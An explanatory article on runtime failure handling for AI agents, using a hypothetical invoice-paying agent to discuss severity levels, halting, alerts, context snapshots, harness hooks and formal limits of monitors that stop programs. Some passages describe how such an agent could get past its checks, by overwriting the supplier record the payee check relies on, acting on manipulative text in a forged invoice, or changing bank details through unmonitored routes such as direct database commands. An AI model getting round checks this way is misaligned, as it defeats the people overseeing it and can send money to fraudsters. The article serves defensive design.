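# Fail-safe failure handling for AI agents: halting on critical failures and notifying humans

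## What a failure-handling policy does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, which let it read files, query databases, run programs, send messages and sometimes move money. These tools sometimes fail, and the data they return can be wrong or out of date. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person usually reads the answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted on the mistake. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report by authors from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, starts from this difference. Because the agent's own actions cause the incident, failures should be caught while the agent is running.

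A failure-handling policy is the set of runtime rules that determines whether an agent retries, carries on with reduced function, asks a person, or halts after each kind of failure. A full policy classifies failures by severity, halts the agent on the critical ones, notifies a person who can act, and saves a snapshot of the agent's state for review. A failure is critical if continuing after it could cause serious or irreversible harm.

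A hypothetical agent pays a company's supplier invoices. It reads each invoice from a shared folder, looks up the supplier in a database, updates the supplier's bank details there if they have changed, and sends the payment. This level of authority is plausible because agents already execute transactions and handle sensitive data, as Srikumar observes in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*.

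### The agent loop and where a policy can step in

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness passes it information and can carry out or refuse the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message.

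To process one invoice, the invoice agent might make three tool calls to read the file, look up the supplier, and send the payment, then write a closing message that reports the invoice as paid. The first two calls only read data. Sending a payment and changing bank details are commit actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent.

When a tool fails, its error message normally returns to the model in the same way as any other output. The model may retry, try another approach or ignore the error, and nothing in the agent loop itself notifies a human. The model's closing message is also weak evidence that the task succeeded. Bolin explains that this message marks the end of the turn because the model has stopped calling tools. That can happen whether or not the task succeeded, for example when a payment never arrived.

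Since the harness handles every call, rules placed there can intervene. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has named points for this purpose, where users can attach hooks. Hooks are small programs or prompts that run automatically, and a hook's effect depends on the point at which it runs.

Before a tool call runs, a hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can block the call. This is the last chance to prevent a commit action. In the invoice agent, the hook could compare the account on the payment order with the account in the supplier database. Blocking one call does not halt the agent. Claude Code reports the reason for the block to the model and continues the loop, so the model can try something else. A halt prevents the agent and anything it started from taking any further action until a person allows a restart.

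A hook that runs after a tool call can warn the model but cannot undo what the tool did. This is too late to stop a payment, but a warning about a lookup can still reach the model before it uses the result. For example, a rule could check when somebody last verified a supplier's details before the model relies on them.

When the agent says it is finished, the harness can check the closing message against evidence, such as the bank's list of completed transfers. If the harness blocks the agent from finishing, Claude Code sends the model back to work, whereas a block usually stops an action. This suits an unfinished job but is the wrong response to a critical failure.

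Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything. Checks across steps matter for the invoice agent because a change of bank details and a payment to the account on record may each look routine, but a large payment to a new account a minute after the details were changed deserves a look.

Another difficulty is that a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network access, may not cover every tool an agent uses. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers are not covered and must enforce their own guardrails. If an invoice agent built this way used a payment tool from an outside server, the sandbox would not protect the call that moves money.

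### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never cause a failure.

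Suppose a supplier closes a bank account and nobody updates the database. The outdated entry is a fault. When the agent looks up the supplier and the old account number enters its prompt, the agent's state contains an error. A failure occurs if the agent then sends money to the old account. A check that catches the old number before the payment keeps the error from becoming a failure.

The chain also runs between components, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. If the file server does not answer, the server has failed, and the agent faces an external fault that it may handle well. A failure-handling policy operates mostly at these boundaries, responding to failing tools and bad information so that the payment service as a whole does not fail.

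Avižienis and colleagues further distinguish failures that a detecting mechanism signals to the user from failures that it does not. The detector can itself go wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service. For agents it is useful to speak of a silent failure whenever the error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. This covers cases in which a signal existed and only the model received it. (In the 2004 taxonomy "silent failure" has another meaning, a system that delivers no output at all.)

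Four failures of the invoice agent differ in these respects. In the simplest, the agent requests an invoice file and the call times out. The failed call has changed nothing, and retrying takes a few seconds.

The second is a stale supplier record. The database returns old bank details without an error, so the harness records the lookup as successful. Only a rule that checks the record's age, or a comparison with another source, could expose the problem.

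A payee mismatch occurs when the invoice and the supplier record give different account numbers. The supplier may have changed banks, the model may have misread a digit, or somebody may have forged the invoice. The agent has a tool that can overwrite the record with the number from the invoice, after which any check that compares the two will pass.

Last, the agent sends a payment and the call times out, so the money may or may not have left the account. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, and moving on could leave the supplier unpaid. The earlier file read also timed out, so a policy that sorts failures by error message alone would treat the two alike.

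### Fail-safe, fail-closed, fail-open and fail-operational

In a fail-safe design, a failure leaves the system in a state that does no harm, as when a gas cooker's valve shuts because the flame has gone out. A fail-closed mechanism blocks when it fails, like an electric door bolt that stays locked when the power goes out. A fail-open mechanism lets things through when it fails, like a bolt that releases when the power goes out. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, like an airliner that can fly after losing an engine.

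Failing closed can conflict with failing safe. A door bolt that stays locked during a fire, for example, can trap people inside. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, *fail safe* means shutting down in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life but may still allow a security compromise. *Fail secure*, the nearest equivalent of fail-closed, preserves security but may still cause damage. For the invoice agent, failing closed is usually also safe, because the company can send a late payment tomorrow but may never recover one that went to a fraudster.

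Refusing access in doubtful cases has been a principle of computer security for at least half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, which is fail-closed in the terms above, a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter from outside and people inside may use only in an emergency.

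They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and people discover it quickly. If the mechanism instead lists what to forbid, a mistake tends to let in somebody who shouldn't have access, and it may go unnoticed in normal use.

Later guidance extends the principle from missing permissions to broken checks. Under a US defence security requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2023), a failing security check should follow the same path as a refusal, so a function that tests whether a user has authorisation should return "false" when it hits an exception. Claude Code's hooks mostly do the opposite by default. If a hook crashes, cannot start or runs out of time, the tool call generally proceeds as if the hook had found no problem. Anthropic warns that a mistyped file path alone can stop a policy check from ever running. Users can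 change the default by setting a hook's failure option to "block". The default presumably suits a programmer whose formatting script has broken, but if the invoice agent's payee check crashed, payments would continue without it.

The 1975 argument does not fully carry over to agents because it relies on somebody noticing the refusal. A person who cannot open a file complains, but a model gets an error message and may simply look for another route. Quick discovery then depends on somebody having built a way to notify a person.

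### Why each of the four parts needs the others

Classification comes first because the other parts depend on it. The classifier may be a fixed rule in the harness or a monitor, which is a program or second model that watches the agent's actions and can raise an alert or trigger a halt. Halting on every timeout would stop the invoice agent several times a day over unread files, while never halting would let it pay the wrong account. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm users and operators or miss the critical failures.

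If an agent halts without alerting anyone, its work stays undone until someone notices. Suppose it stops at a payee mismatch on Friday evening and sends no message. The halt blocks the fraudulent payment, but it also holds up payments to legitimate suppliers, and the company finds out only when they call. An alert, a message to a named person who is expected to act on it, prevents this. But the agent must also halt, because if the alert arrives at two in the morning and the agent keeps working through the queue, it may send dozens of payments before anyone reads the message.

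The person who reads the alert has to decide whether to restart the agent, so they need to know which invoices it has paid, which payment has an unknown outcome and what information it was working from. A context snapshot records what the agent knew and the state of its surroundings at the moment of failure. It complements the trace, the time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. The requirement on STIG Viewer likewise pairs failure to a known safe state with preserved state information, to make the restart less disruptive. The timing of the snapshot matters because Codex, as Bolin describes, replaces a conversation that grows too long for the model with a shorter list of items, so the prompt at the end of a long run may no longer hold the tool result that explains the failure. If the agent keeps running after the snapshot, the bank balance and supplier records change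 and the snapshot goes out of date.

An agent that halts, notifies a human and saves its state comes close to what distributed computing theorists call fail-stop. A fail-stop component halts when it fails, lets other components detect that it has halted and leaves its saved state readable.

### Halting against recovering

The main dispute is whether an agent should stop at a serious failure or repair the damage and carry on. The main argument for stopping is that some actions cannot be undone. Partnership on AI's examples include financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages. A halt is also easier to design than a recovery routine, because recovery requires identifying what went wrong. Srikumar makes the related point that constraints on agents depend on somebody predicting the failures, while monitoring is for failures that nobody predicted.

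But most failures are more like the unread file than the forged invoice, and each unnecessary halt takes up staff time and delays payments. Halting can also be unsafe. If the agent halts just after it has overwritten a supplier's bank details, the company's next manual payment run will use the new, unverified account. The policy therefore needs a safe state, a condition of the agent and the systems it touches in which waiting does no further harm. Reaching that state may take an extra action, such as restoring the old details or freezing the supplier's record. The agent could also *fail soft*, NIST's term for shutting down only the affected, non-essential functions. For example, the invoice agent could keep reading and sorting invoices while payments wait.

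*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for recovery. It tested a separate software layer that checked the actions proposed by simulated embodied agents, the kind that control robots. The layer checked each action beforehand, monitored its execution, and could roll back or hand control to a person. Across 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during execution, unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded while complying fully with the policy. The rival designs that filtered actions beforehand did so equally well, so the gain came from monitoring execution and structured recovery.

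These numbers support both sides. Recovery usually worked, but execution still continued unsafely in more than a fifth of the drift cases, and the layer detected only 61.3% of failures at runtime. The trials also took place in simulation, where a bad rollback harms nobody, whereas a supplier payment may be impossible to reverse. Much therefore depends on whether the harness can tell, when a failure occurs, what kind it is and whether its effects are reversible. The payee mismatch can be detected before the money moves, but the stale record produces no signal that could trigger a halt or a recovery.

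## Design reasoning: sorting failures by severity and deciding when to halt

When a tool call fails, the harness must use the error message, the tool's name and the call's arguments to decide whether to retry, continue with reduced functionality, ask a human or halt. Designers can settle this choice in advance by assigning each kind of failure a severity level and each level a response, but it is hard to decide what the severity scale should measure.

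### Why a list of causes is not a severity scale

Many published classifications of agent failures sort them by cause. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), for systems in which several language models work together. The conference version derives the taxonomy from 150 traces, with high agreement between annotators (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the accompanying dataset covers more than 1,600 traces. MAST's 14 failure modes fall under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. One mode, needless repetition of a step, covers both the invoice agent reading a file twice and the agent repeating a payment. The first wastes a few seconds and the second pays the supplier twice, so counting how often the mode occurs doesn't measure the harm.

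*SHIELDA*, a framework for handling exceptions at runtime, goes further and attaches a response to each cause. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and found 36 types of exception in 12 parts of an agent and its surroundings, such as its goal, memory and tools. A classifier identifies the type of exception, the affected part and the phase of work, then looks up a handling pattern. For a failed tool call, the pattern is to retry with growing pauses and involve a human or another fallback only if the retries fail. This is right for the unread invoice file, but if the classifier gave the timed-out payment the same label, the harness might pay the supplier twice before anyone heard of a problem.

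The paper's case study doesn't test this danger. A coding agent tried to change a protected file on GitHub, which rejected the change because the agent lacked permission. Retrying was useless but harmless. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the monitoring component by going through the logs by hand, and traced the rejection back to the agent's original plan.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) gives each unsafe run separate labels for what caused the risk, how the agent failed and what harm could result. An agent that fails to validate a tool's output could lose money if it pays invoices, or only waste someone's time if it summarises meetings. Harm can also depend on whose interests are at issue. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the same act may serve one party faithfully and fail another.

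The cause of a failure still matters for choosing a remedy. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organisations staffed by agents, sorts errors into transient, deterministic and systemic ones. A transient error, such as a timeout, may justify a retry. A deterministic error, such as a missing permission, will block the same call every time. A systemic error, which affects several groups of agents, trips a breaker for the whole organisation. The cause indicates whether a retry could work, but whether the harness should attempt one also depends on the harm it could do.

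### Severity scales from safety engineering

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, has four severity categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted them to agents that process business documents. In their version a catastrophic failure compromises the integrity of the whole process, and automated processing must halt. A critical failure produces materially wrong results, which a human must review before anyone relies on them. For marginal failures, which leave degraded but usable results, periodic sampling is enough, and software handles the negligible ones. (Their "critical" is therefore milder than a critical failure as defined here, which requires a halt.)

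Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) scores failures to decide which to work on first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* summarises the steps. A team draws the process as a flowchart, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores every failure for severity, probability of occurrence and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. Failures that are harder to detect get a higher detectability score. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

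The known objection is that multiplying the scores is meaningless because they are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, a Quality Digest column, Wheeler (2011) argues that even addition requires equal distances between numbers, which rankings lack.

Suppose the invoice company scores a forged invoice at 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, for a product of 100. Misfiled invoices score 3, 9 and 4, for a product of 108, so misfiling gets attention first. If the company relabels the top severity category from 10 to 11, the order of the categories stays the same, but the forged invoice now scores 110 and moves ahead. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary label, it is a poor basis for deciding when to halt.

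According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN Calculator*, a vendor's guide, the car industry's newer handbook replaces the product of the three ratings with a table in which users look them up together, so that frequent trivial failures can't outrank a severe one. MIL-STD-882E also uses a table to combine severity and probability.

FMEA's detection score helps designers identify failures that would go unnoticed and therefore need a monitor. Once a check has caught a failure at runtime, however, how hard it was to catch no longer affects how much harm the failure can do. Boston and colleagues replace detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, although their experiment used severity alone.

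A test of the method used 220 runs of a deliberately unfinished auditing system that read invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and fixed rules sent 243 of them to a person. That left far less to review, but 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden system files as missing documents. None of the findings reached the level that requires a halt, so the experiment did not test the halting rule.

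The monitors also failed to distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. One type of planted error was a mismatch in vendor information, similar to the invoice agent's payee mismatch. The system applied the wrong template to every document, and the resulting noise hid the planted errors. Sorting by severity only helps with failures that a check has already caught.

### What makes an agent's failure severe

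Partnership on AI names three factors that determine how much failure detection an agent needs. *Stakes* are how serious a failure's consequences could be. They are high if an agent can reach sensitive financial data, create legal liability or alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. *Affordances* are what the agent's architecture lets it do. An agent that chooses and chains its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with predefined tools and a fixed workflow.

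Reversibility is the most useful of the three factors for grading a particular failure of the invoice agent, because it varies from call to call while the agent's high stakes and rather narrow affordances stay the same.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a strict test for reversibility. A tool call is exactly reversible only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A supplier payment fails this test because the money is in someone else's account. Overwriting the supplier's bank details passes if the harness saved the old details first, but only until somebody pays an invoice using the new ones.

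Waghmare and Sufi's scale runs from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, for disclosures to outsiders and any call the system doesn't recognise. Fixed rules assign each call a level based on the tool and its arguments, without using a model. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, since an action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Tool makers' own labels are an unreliable basis for such a scale. MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but its specification warns against relying on these marks unless they come from a trusted source. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks into their own classes, 118 of 481 tools received a different class from the one in their draft register. The register isn't reliable either. A co-author who reviewed 148 of its ratings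 with AI assistance agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the rest higher.

The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) also considers whether an action reaches beyond the user's own objects and whether it gives someone else lasting access. The scale in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes how autonomous the agent was when it failed and how likely the failure is to be detected before it does harm. The paper acknowledges that its severity ratings are illustrative judgements that nobody has validated.

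### Four levels for the invoice agent

The table below combines the military standard's four levels with reversibility and outside effects. It matches each level to one of the four possible responses in a failure-handling policy.

| Level | What defines it | Response | Invoice failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The failed call changed nothing | Retry a limited number of times and log the failure | Reading an invoice file times out | A second attempt costs only a few seconds |
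| Marginal | One item is unreliable, but nothing has left the company | Degrade: set the item aside and continue with the rest | A supplier record is older than the age limit | No money has moved, and staff can verify the details before the invoice is due |
| Serious | An outside effect may have occurred, and the damage is limited and probably recoverable | Ask: suspend that kind of action until a person answers | A payment times out and may or may not have gone through | A duplicate payment would go to a genuine supplier, who can return it |
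| Critical | Continuing could cause serious or irreversible harm | Halt, alert a named person and save a context snapshot | The invoice and the supplier record give different account numbers | Money sent to a forger may be gone for good, and the agent can overwrite the record that the check relies on |

The stale record's severity level assumes that a rule checks the record's age. The levels also depend on the system's design. If the bank accepted each payment reference only once and ignored repeats, retrying the timed-out payment would be harmless, and the failure would drop to negligible. But if the harness couldn't suspend payments separately, the same failure would be critical, because only a full halt would keep more payments from going out.

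A company that runs several agents must also decide how far a halt should reach. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* distinguishes stops for a single task, for a group of agents and for the whole organisation. An automatic tripwire may shut down a group, but only a human may stop the organisation, with a single action that is always available. If three copies of the invoice agent share a supplier database and one finds a forged invoice, the other two could still pay the forger if only that copy were stopped.

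### When a halt is worth its cost

Calling a failure critical implies that halting would do less harm than continuing. Let *H* be the harm from halting, mostly staff time and late payments. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will cause damage, given the failure that has just occurred, and let *D* be the amount of that damage.

Assume for now that a halt prevents all of the damage. Continuing costs *pD* on average, while halting costs *H* whether or not anything was wrong. Halting is cheaper when *pD* > *H*, which means

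*p* > *H* / *D*

If a halt costs $100 and a fraudulent payment would lose $20,000, the threshold is 100/20,000, or 0.5%. At that threshold, the company would spend $20,000 on 200 halts to prevent one $20,000 loss. A sensible rule can therefore produce up to 199 needless halts for each useful one, which affects how people treat the alerts.

The company rarely needs an exact probability. If it believes that between 2% and 20% of payee mismatches are fraudulent, the agent should halt, because the whole range is above 0.5%. For the unread file, *D* might be $5 of wasted time. *H*/*D* is then 20, and since no probability exceeds 1, halting is never worthwhile. The estimates matter most for failures in between, such as the payment with an unknown outcome. They also have to be real quantities rather than severity scores from 1 to 10, because dividing ordinal scores is as meaningless as multiplying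 them.

A halt often prevents only part of the damage. If it prevents a fraction *e*, halting saves *peD* on average, and the threshold rises to *H*/(*eD*). Suppose the agent has already overwritten a supplier's bank details when it halts, and there is a 60% chance that staff will manually pay the new account before anyone reviews the case. The halt then prevents 40% of the expected damage, and the threshold becomes 100/(0.4 × 20,000), or 1.25%.

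A halt can also cause harm of its own, even when nothing was wrong. A supplier who isn't paid on time may hold back a delivery. If *S* is the average cost of such harm, the full rule is

*p* > (*H* + *S*) / (*eD*)

With *S* at $500 and a fully effective halt, the threshold is 600/20,000, or 3%. If the halt also leaves the overwritten record in place, the threshold is 600/8,000, or 7.5%. A 5% fraud risk would then no longer justify a halt, even though the danger is unchanged.

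Making the halt safer is better than letting the agent carry on paying. If the harness restores the old bank details as part of the halt, *e* returns to about 1 and the threshold falls back to 3%. Having somebody on call to make urgent payments by hand would also reduce *S*. A safe state therefore makes halting worthwhile at a much lower probability of damage.

Instead of halting fully at a payee mismatch, the harness could hold that one invoice, at a cost of perhaps $10, and let the agent continue with the others. A full halt would cost $90 more, which is worth spending only if it prevents damage elsewhere in the queue. It would prevent none if the mismatch came from a typing error on one invoice. But the model may be misreading digits on every invoice, or the forged invoice may contain text written to manipulate the model. The agent could also use its tool for overwriting supplier records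 to get past the check. If the company removed that tool, holding the invoice might be enough, and the company could downgrade the mismatch to serious.

Finally, the rule treats a loss that would bankrupt the company like any other large loss. A company can reasonably set a fixed limit on losses and halt the agent whenever a possible loss exceeds it, regardless of the estimated probability.

### Failures that the table alone cannot settle

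Minor failures can add up. Suppose the agent misreads a shipping charge and overpays by $40 on each invoice. No single overpayment justifies a halt that costs $100, but with 500 invoices left, the possible damage is $20,000, and the threshold for halting is again 0.5%. *D* should therefore include the damage from everything the agent may still do if it continues.

To apply this, the harness needs a running count that the agent can't reset. AWS's guidance for agent builders, *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, recommends both a cap on retries in a single run and a circuit breaker, a shared counter that blocks further retries across all runs once their total reaches a limit. AWS warns that limits on single runs don't protect the whole system. The invoice agent similarly needs a running total of overpayments from each cause, kept across runs and restarts.

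Severity scales differ in how they treat multiple failures. A grading prompt in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) puts repeated failures in the medium band, however many there are. The top level in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* requires at least two completed actions of increasing severity. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details and then pays the new account would reach that level, but one that makes 500 overpayments of $40 each would not, because no overpayment is worse than the one before.

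If a payment tool call has an unknown outcome, the harness should assume that the payment went through until it has evidence to the contrary, and check the bank's list of completed transfers before doing anything else. If the payment is on the list, the harness can record it and lift the suspension. If it isn't, the transfer may still be in progress, so a retry could still duplicate it. AWS suggests substituting another tool when a tool call fails. That works for a broken search engine, but substituting a second payment service could pay the supplier twice.

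If the model grades its own failure, it may use information that a fixed rule can't capture, for example that the supplier announced a change of bank last week. But the error that caused the failure can also distort the grade. A model that has misread the account number compares the wrong number with the record, and a forged invoice may include a note saying that the new account is routine. Models may also fail to notice their own failures.

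*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a language model as a judge to read the trace and score each error from 0 to 10. A separate judge is less tied to the agent's reasoning, but it has only the trace to work from. If the trace records a payment as sent and the money never arrives, the judge will miss the error. The separate layer that Qin and colleagues tested makes the decision outside the agent's model, using rules that operators can inspect and test on their own.

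For the invoice agent, a reasonable compromise is to let the model raise a severity level but never lower one, so that a mistaken grade causes at most an unnecessary halt. The model can halt on an odd invoice even when no rule requires it. If it assesses a payee mismatch as harmless, it can include its reasons in the alert, but a person decides.

### Should an unknown failure count as critical?

Some failures will match no rule. Waghmare and Sufi put unrecognised calls in their most severe class, in line with the old security principle of refusing anything not explicitly permitted.

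The threshold also supports halting on unrecognised failures. When a halt costs $100 and the damage could reach $20,000, continuing makes sense only if the probability of damage is below 0.5%. Nobody can be that confident about a failure they have never seen. Srikumar also points out that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted, and it would be much less useful for that purpose if the agent could continue after every unfamiliar one.

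The objection to such a rule is that it stops too much useful work. New kinds of error message appear whenever a supplier changes its website or a tool gets an update, and most are harmless. When retries run out, AWS advises falling back to another method or to human review rather than terminating the task.

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs gives some idea of how often a cautious gate would interrupt people. Their gate requests approval for every call unless it is read-only or exactly reversible. Across 1,209 runs without any attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

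These figures cover every request the gate would have made, so they don't show how many interruptions the default for unknown calls caused. A simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have produced 1,895 requests, almost as many. Most of the interruptions therefore came from stopping at actions that change something, and finer classification did little to reduce them. The replay also kept counting after the first request, although a real refusal might have ended the run.

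The argument for halting is strongest when the agent was changing something outside itself. If an unfamiliar error occurs while the invoice agent is reading a file, *D* is close to zero, and the harness can retry once and set the invoice aside. If the same error occurs during a payment or a change of bank details, *D* may be $20,000, and the harness should halt. The default therefore depends on which call failed, and the harness can identify the call even when it can't interpret the error.

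This only works if the list of harmless calls is accurate. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, may call a function that changes something. A rule should list the specific queries that are safe and treat any other query as a possible change. After each halt on an unknown failure, the person who reviews it can assign the failure a severity level, so that the agent does not halt for the same error again if the error is harmless.

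## Formal theory: what a halt can and cannot guarantee

Once a failure is classified as critical, the harness still has to stop the agent, and it may be unable to stop some of the work the agent has already started, such as a payment that has reached the bank or a second agent. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied what a stop can guarantee, first for failing processors and later for untrusted programs.

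### Fail-stop processors

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, split the idea into three properties. The processor must halt in time, let any other processor detect the halt, and keep the stable part of its storage intact and readable to all the others after any failure.

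Halting alone is not enough when the work has to be done on time. Other processors must take over from the halted one, so they need to know that it has stopped and how far it got.

Halting, notifying and saving a snapshot differ from these fail-stop properties in two ways. First, the harness has to send an alert, because people don't read status flags. Second, a fail-stop processor writes to stable storage as it works, so it doesn't need to save anything when it fails. A harness that asks a malfunctioning agent to write its own snapshot lacks this protection.

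Halting before the effects become visible is a strict requirement, but it allows mistakes that stay inside the agent. Misreading an account number harms no one until the invoice agent sends a payment or changes a record. The check should therefore run immediately before each commit action.

According to Schneider, real processors have none of the three properties, and most aren't even good approximations. No finite amount of hardware can provide them fully, because a finite number of failures could disable every error detector. He therefore designed an approximation that works if at most *k* components fail. It runs the same program on *k* + 1 processors and keeps copies of the stable storage on 2*k* + 1 processors.

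To survive one failure, for example, two processors run the program and three store the data. Each time the program writes to stable storage, the storage processors compare the two requests and carry out the write if the requests match. If the requests differ or one is missing, the storage processors set a variable called *failed* to true, signal both copies of the program to halt, and accept no further writes. Checking only the writes is enough because a failure can affect other processors only through them.

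Comparing two copies can reveal a disagreement but not which copy is wrong, so the healthy one halts as well. The invoice agent has the same problem when the payee on an invoice doesn't match the supplier record. The mismatch shows that one of them is wrong, and a person has to find out which.

The guarantee fails if both copies make the same mistake. Schneider's copies run on separate processors so that their hardware fails independently, but a bug in the shared program would still produce two identical wrong writes. Two copies of a language model that read the same forged invoice would probably both output the forger's account number. Comparing the invoice with a record from another source is a better check, though it would also fail if that record were stale.

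A halt is therefore only as good as the detection that triggers it. Qin and colleagues varied the detection rate of their runtime layer across its full range and found a trade-off between detection and unsafe continuation.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

Halting cannot enforce some policies, even with perfect detection and full control. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

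Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, if a run σ violates a safety property *P*, there is some step *i* by which the violation has become irreparable:

if σ ∉ *P*, then for some *i*, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

Here σ[..*i*] is the run up to step *i*. "The agent never pays an unverified account" is a safety property because the first such payment violates it and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A monitor can stop the agent just before that payment.

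"The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it next, so the monitor never reaches a point where it has to step in. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop.

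Safety properties can depend on the history of a run. Schneider specifies them with small state machines, such as one that forbids sending messages after the program has read a file. A similar machine for the invoice agent has two states for each supplier, *verified* and *changed*. Overwriting the bank details moves the supplier to *changed*, and a person's confirmation moves it back. The machine has no transition for a payment in the *changed* state, so an attempted payment ends the run. This stops a payment that looks routine on its own but is suspicious soon after a change of bank details.

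Some policies depend on how different possible runs compare. For example, whether the agent's emails leak one supplier's prices to another depends on what the emails would have contained if the prices had been different. A monitor that sees only one run can't check this. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as not letting the agent email anyone after opening a price list, but this also blocks harmless emails.

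The result also separates halting from notifying. "A person eventually reads the alert" is a liveness property, so no stopping rule can guarantee it. Adding a 15-minute deadline turns it into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. Schneider points out that stopping a program doesn't stop time, so the deadline passes whether or not the agent is running.

The company can enforce a related rule that the agent sends no payment once an alert has gone unanswered for 15 minutes. This rule restricts the agent's actions and doesn't depend on what people do.

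Schneider's proof sets an upper limit on what such a monitor can achieve. Reaching that limit requires that the monitor can stop the program and detect every relevant step, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Detecting every step is hard because, as Schneider notes, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. The invoice agent might change bank details through the intended tool, a direct database command or a spreadsheet import. A rule that covers only the intended tool misses the other two.

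Several monitors of this kind can run on the same program and together enforce all of their policies, so the company can add one rule at a time. But each added rule can only remove behaviour. An agent that never does anything satisfies every rule of this kind, so satisfying them all is no evidence that an agent is useful.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor may have options besides termination. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only end the run. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, much as Claude Code's hooks block one tool call and let the agent continue. An insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do all three.

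Their main example is a market where customers must pay for any apples they take. Taking apples without paying breaks the rule, but paying next corrects the violation, so the rule isn't a safety property. An edit automaton holds back the *take* action and releases it together with the payment. If the customer does something else, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction, so the customer never takes the apples.

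An edit automaton can hold actions back until the whole sequence is valid, which lets it enforce any property of runs that end. For example, the invoice agent's harness could keep a change of bank details as a draft and write it to the database only after the supplier confirms it. If the agent halts before then, the database still holds the old details and needs no repair.

This extra power depends on the agent being able to continue while its action waits. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must let each valid action through before the program produces the next one. Under this constraint, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions. They observe that interactive programs usually work this way, because an action must return a value before the program can continue. An agent loop does too, since the model waits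 for the result of each tool call.

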